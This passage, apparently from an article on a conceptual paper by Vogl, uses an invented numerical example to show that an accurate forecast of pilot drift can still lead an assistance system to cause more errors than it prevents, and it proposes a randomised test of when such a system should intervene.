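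The decision to act needs separate evidence, as an invented example shows. Suppose that in 20 of 1,000 such moments, the pilot would drift too far without help. If the forecast catches 90 per cent of these and gives false alarms in 10 per cent of the others, the system will intervene 116 times, but only 18 of those pilots would have drifted too far. If the help prevents half of those 18 errors but distracts one in ten of the other 98 pilots enough to cause an error, it prevents nine errors and causes about ten. The system therefore slightly increases the number of errors, even though its forecast is quite accurate.

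Vogl's paper is a conceptual analysis, and he acknowledges that nobody has shown these checks improve decisions or results. The checks would also add hidden conditions that could make the system harder for pilots to predict. An experimenter could test the decision to act by having the system respond to a random half of its high-risk forecasts and comparing what happens next in each half. Without that comparison, a team that sees pilots recover after an intervention cannot tell whether the intervention helped or the difficult moment had passed on its own.
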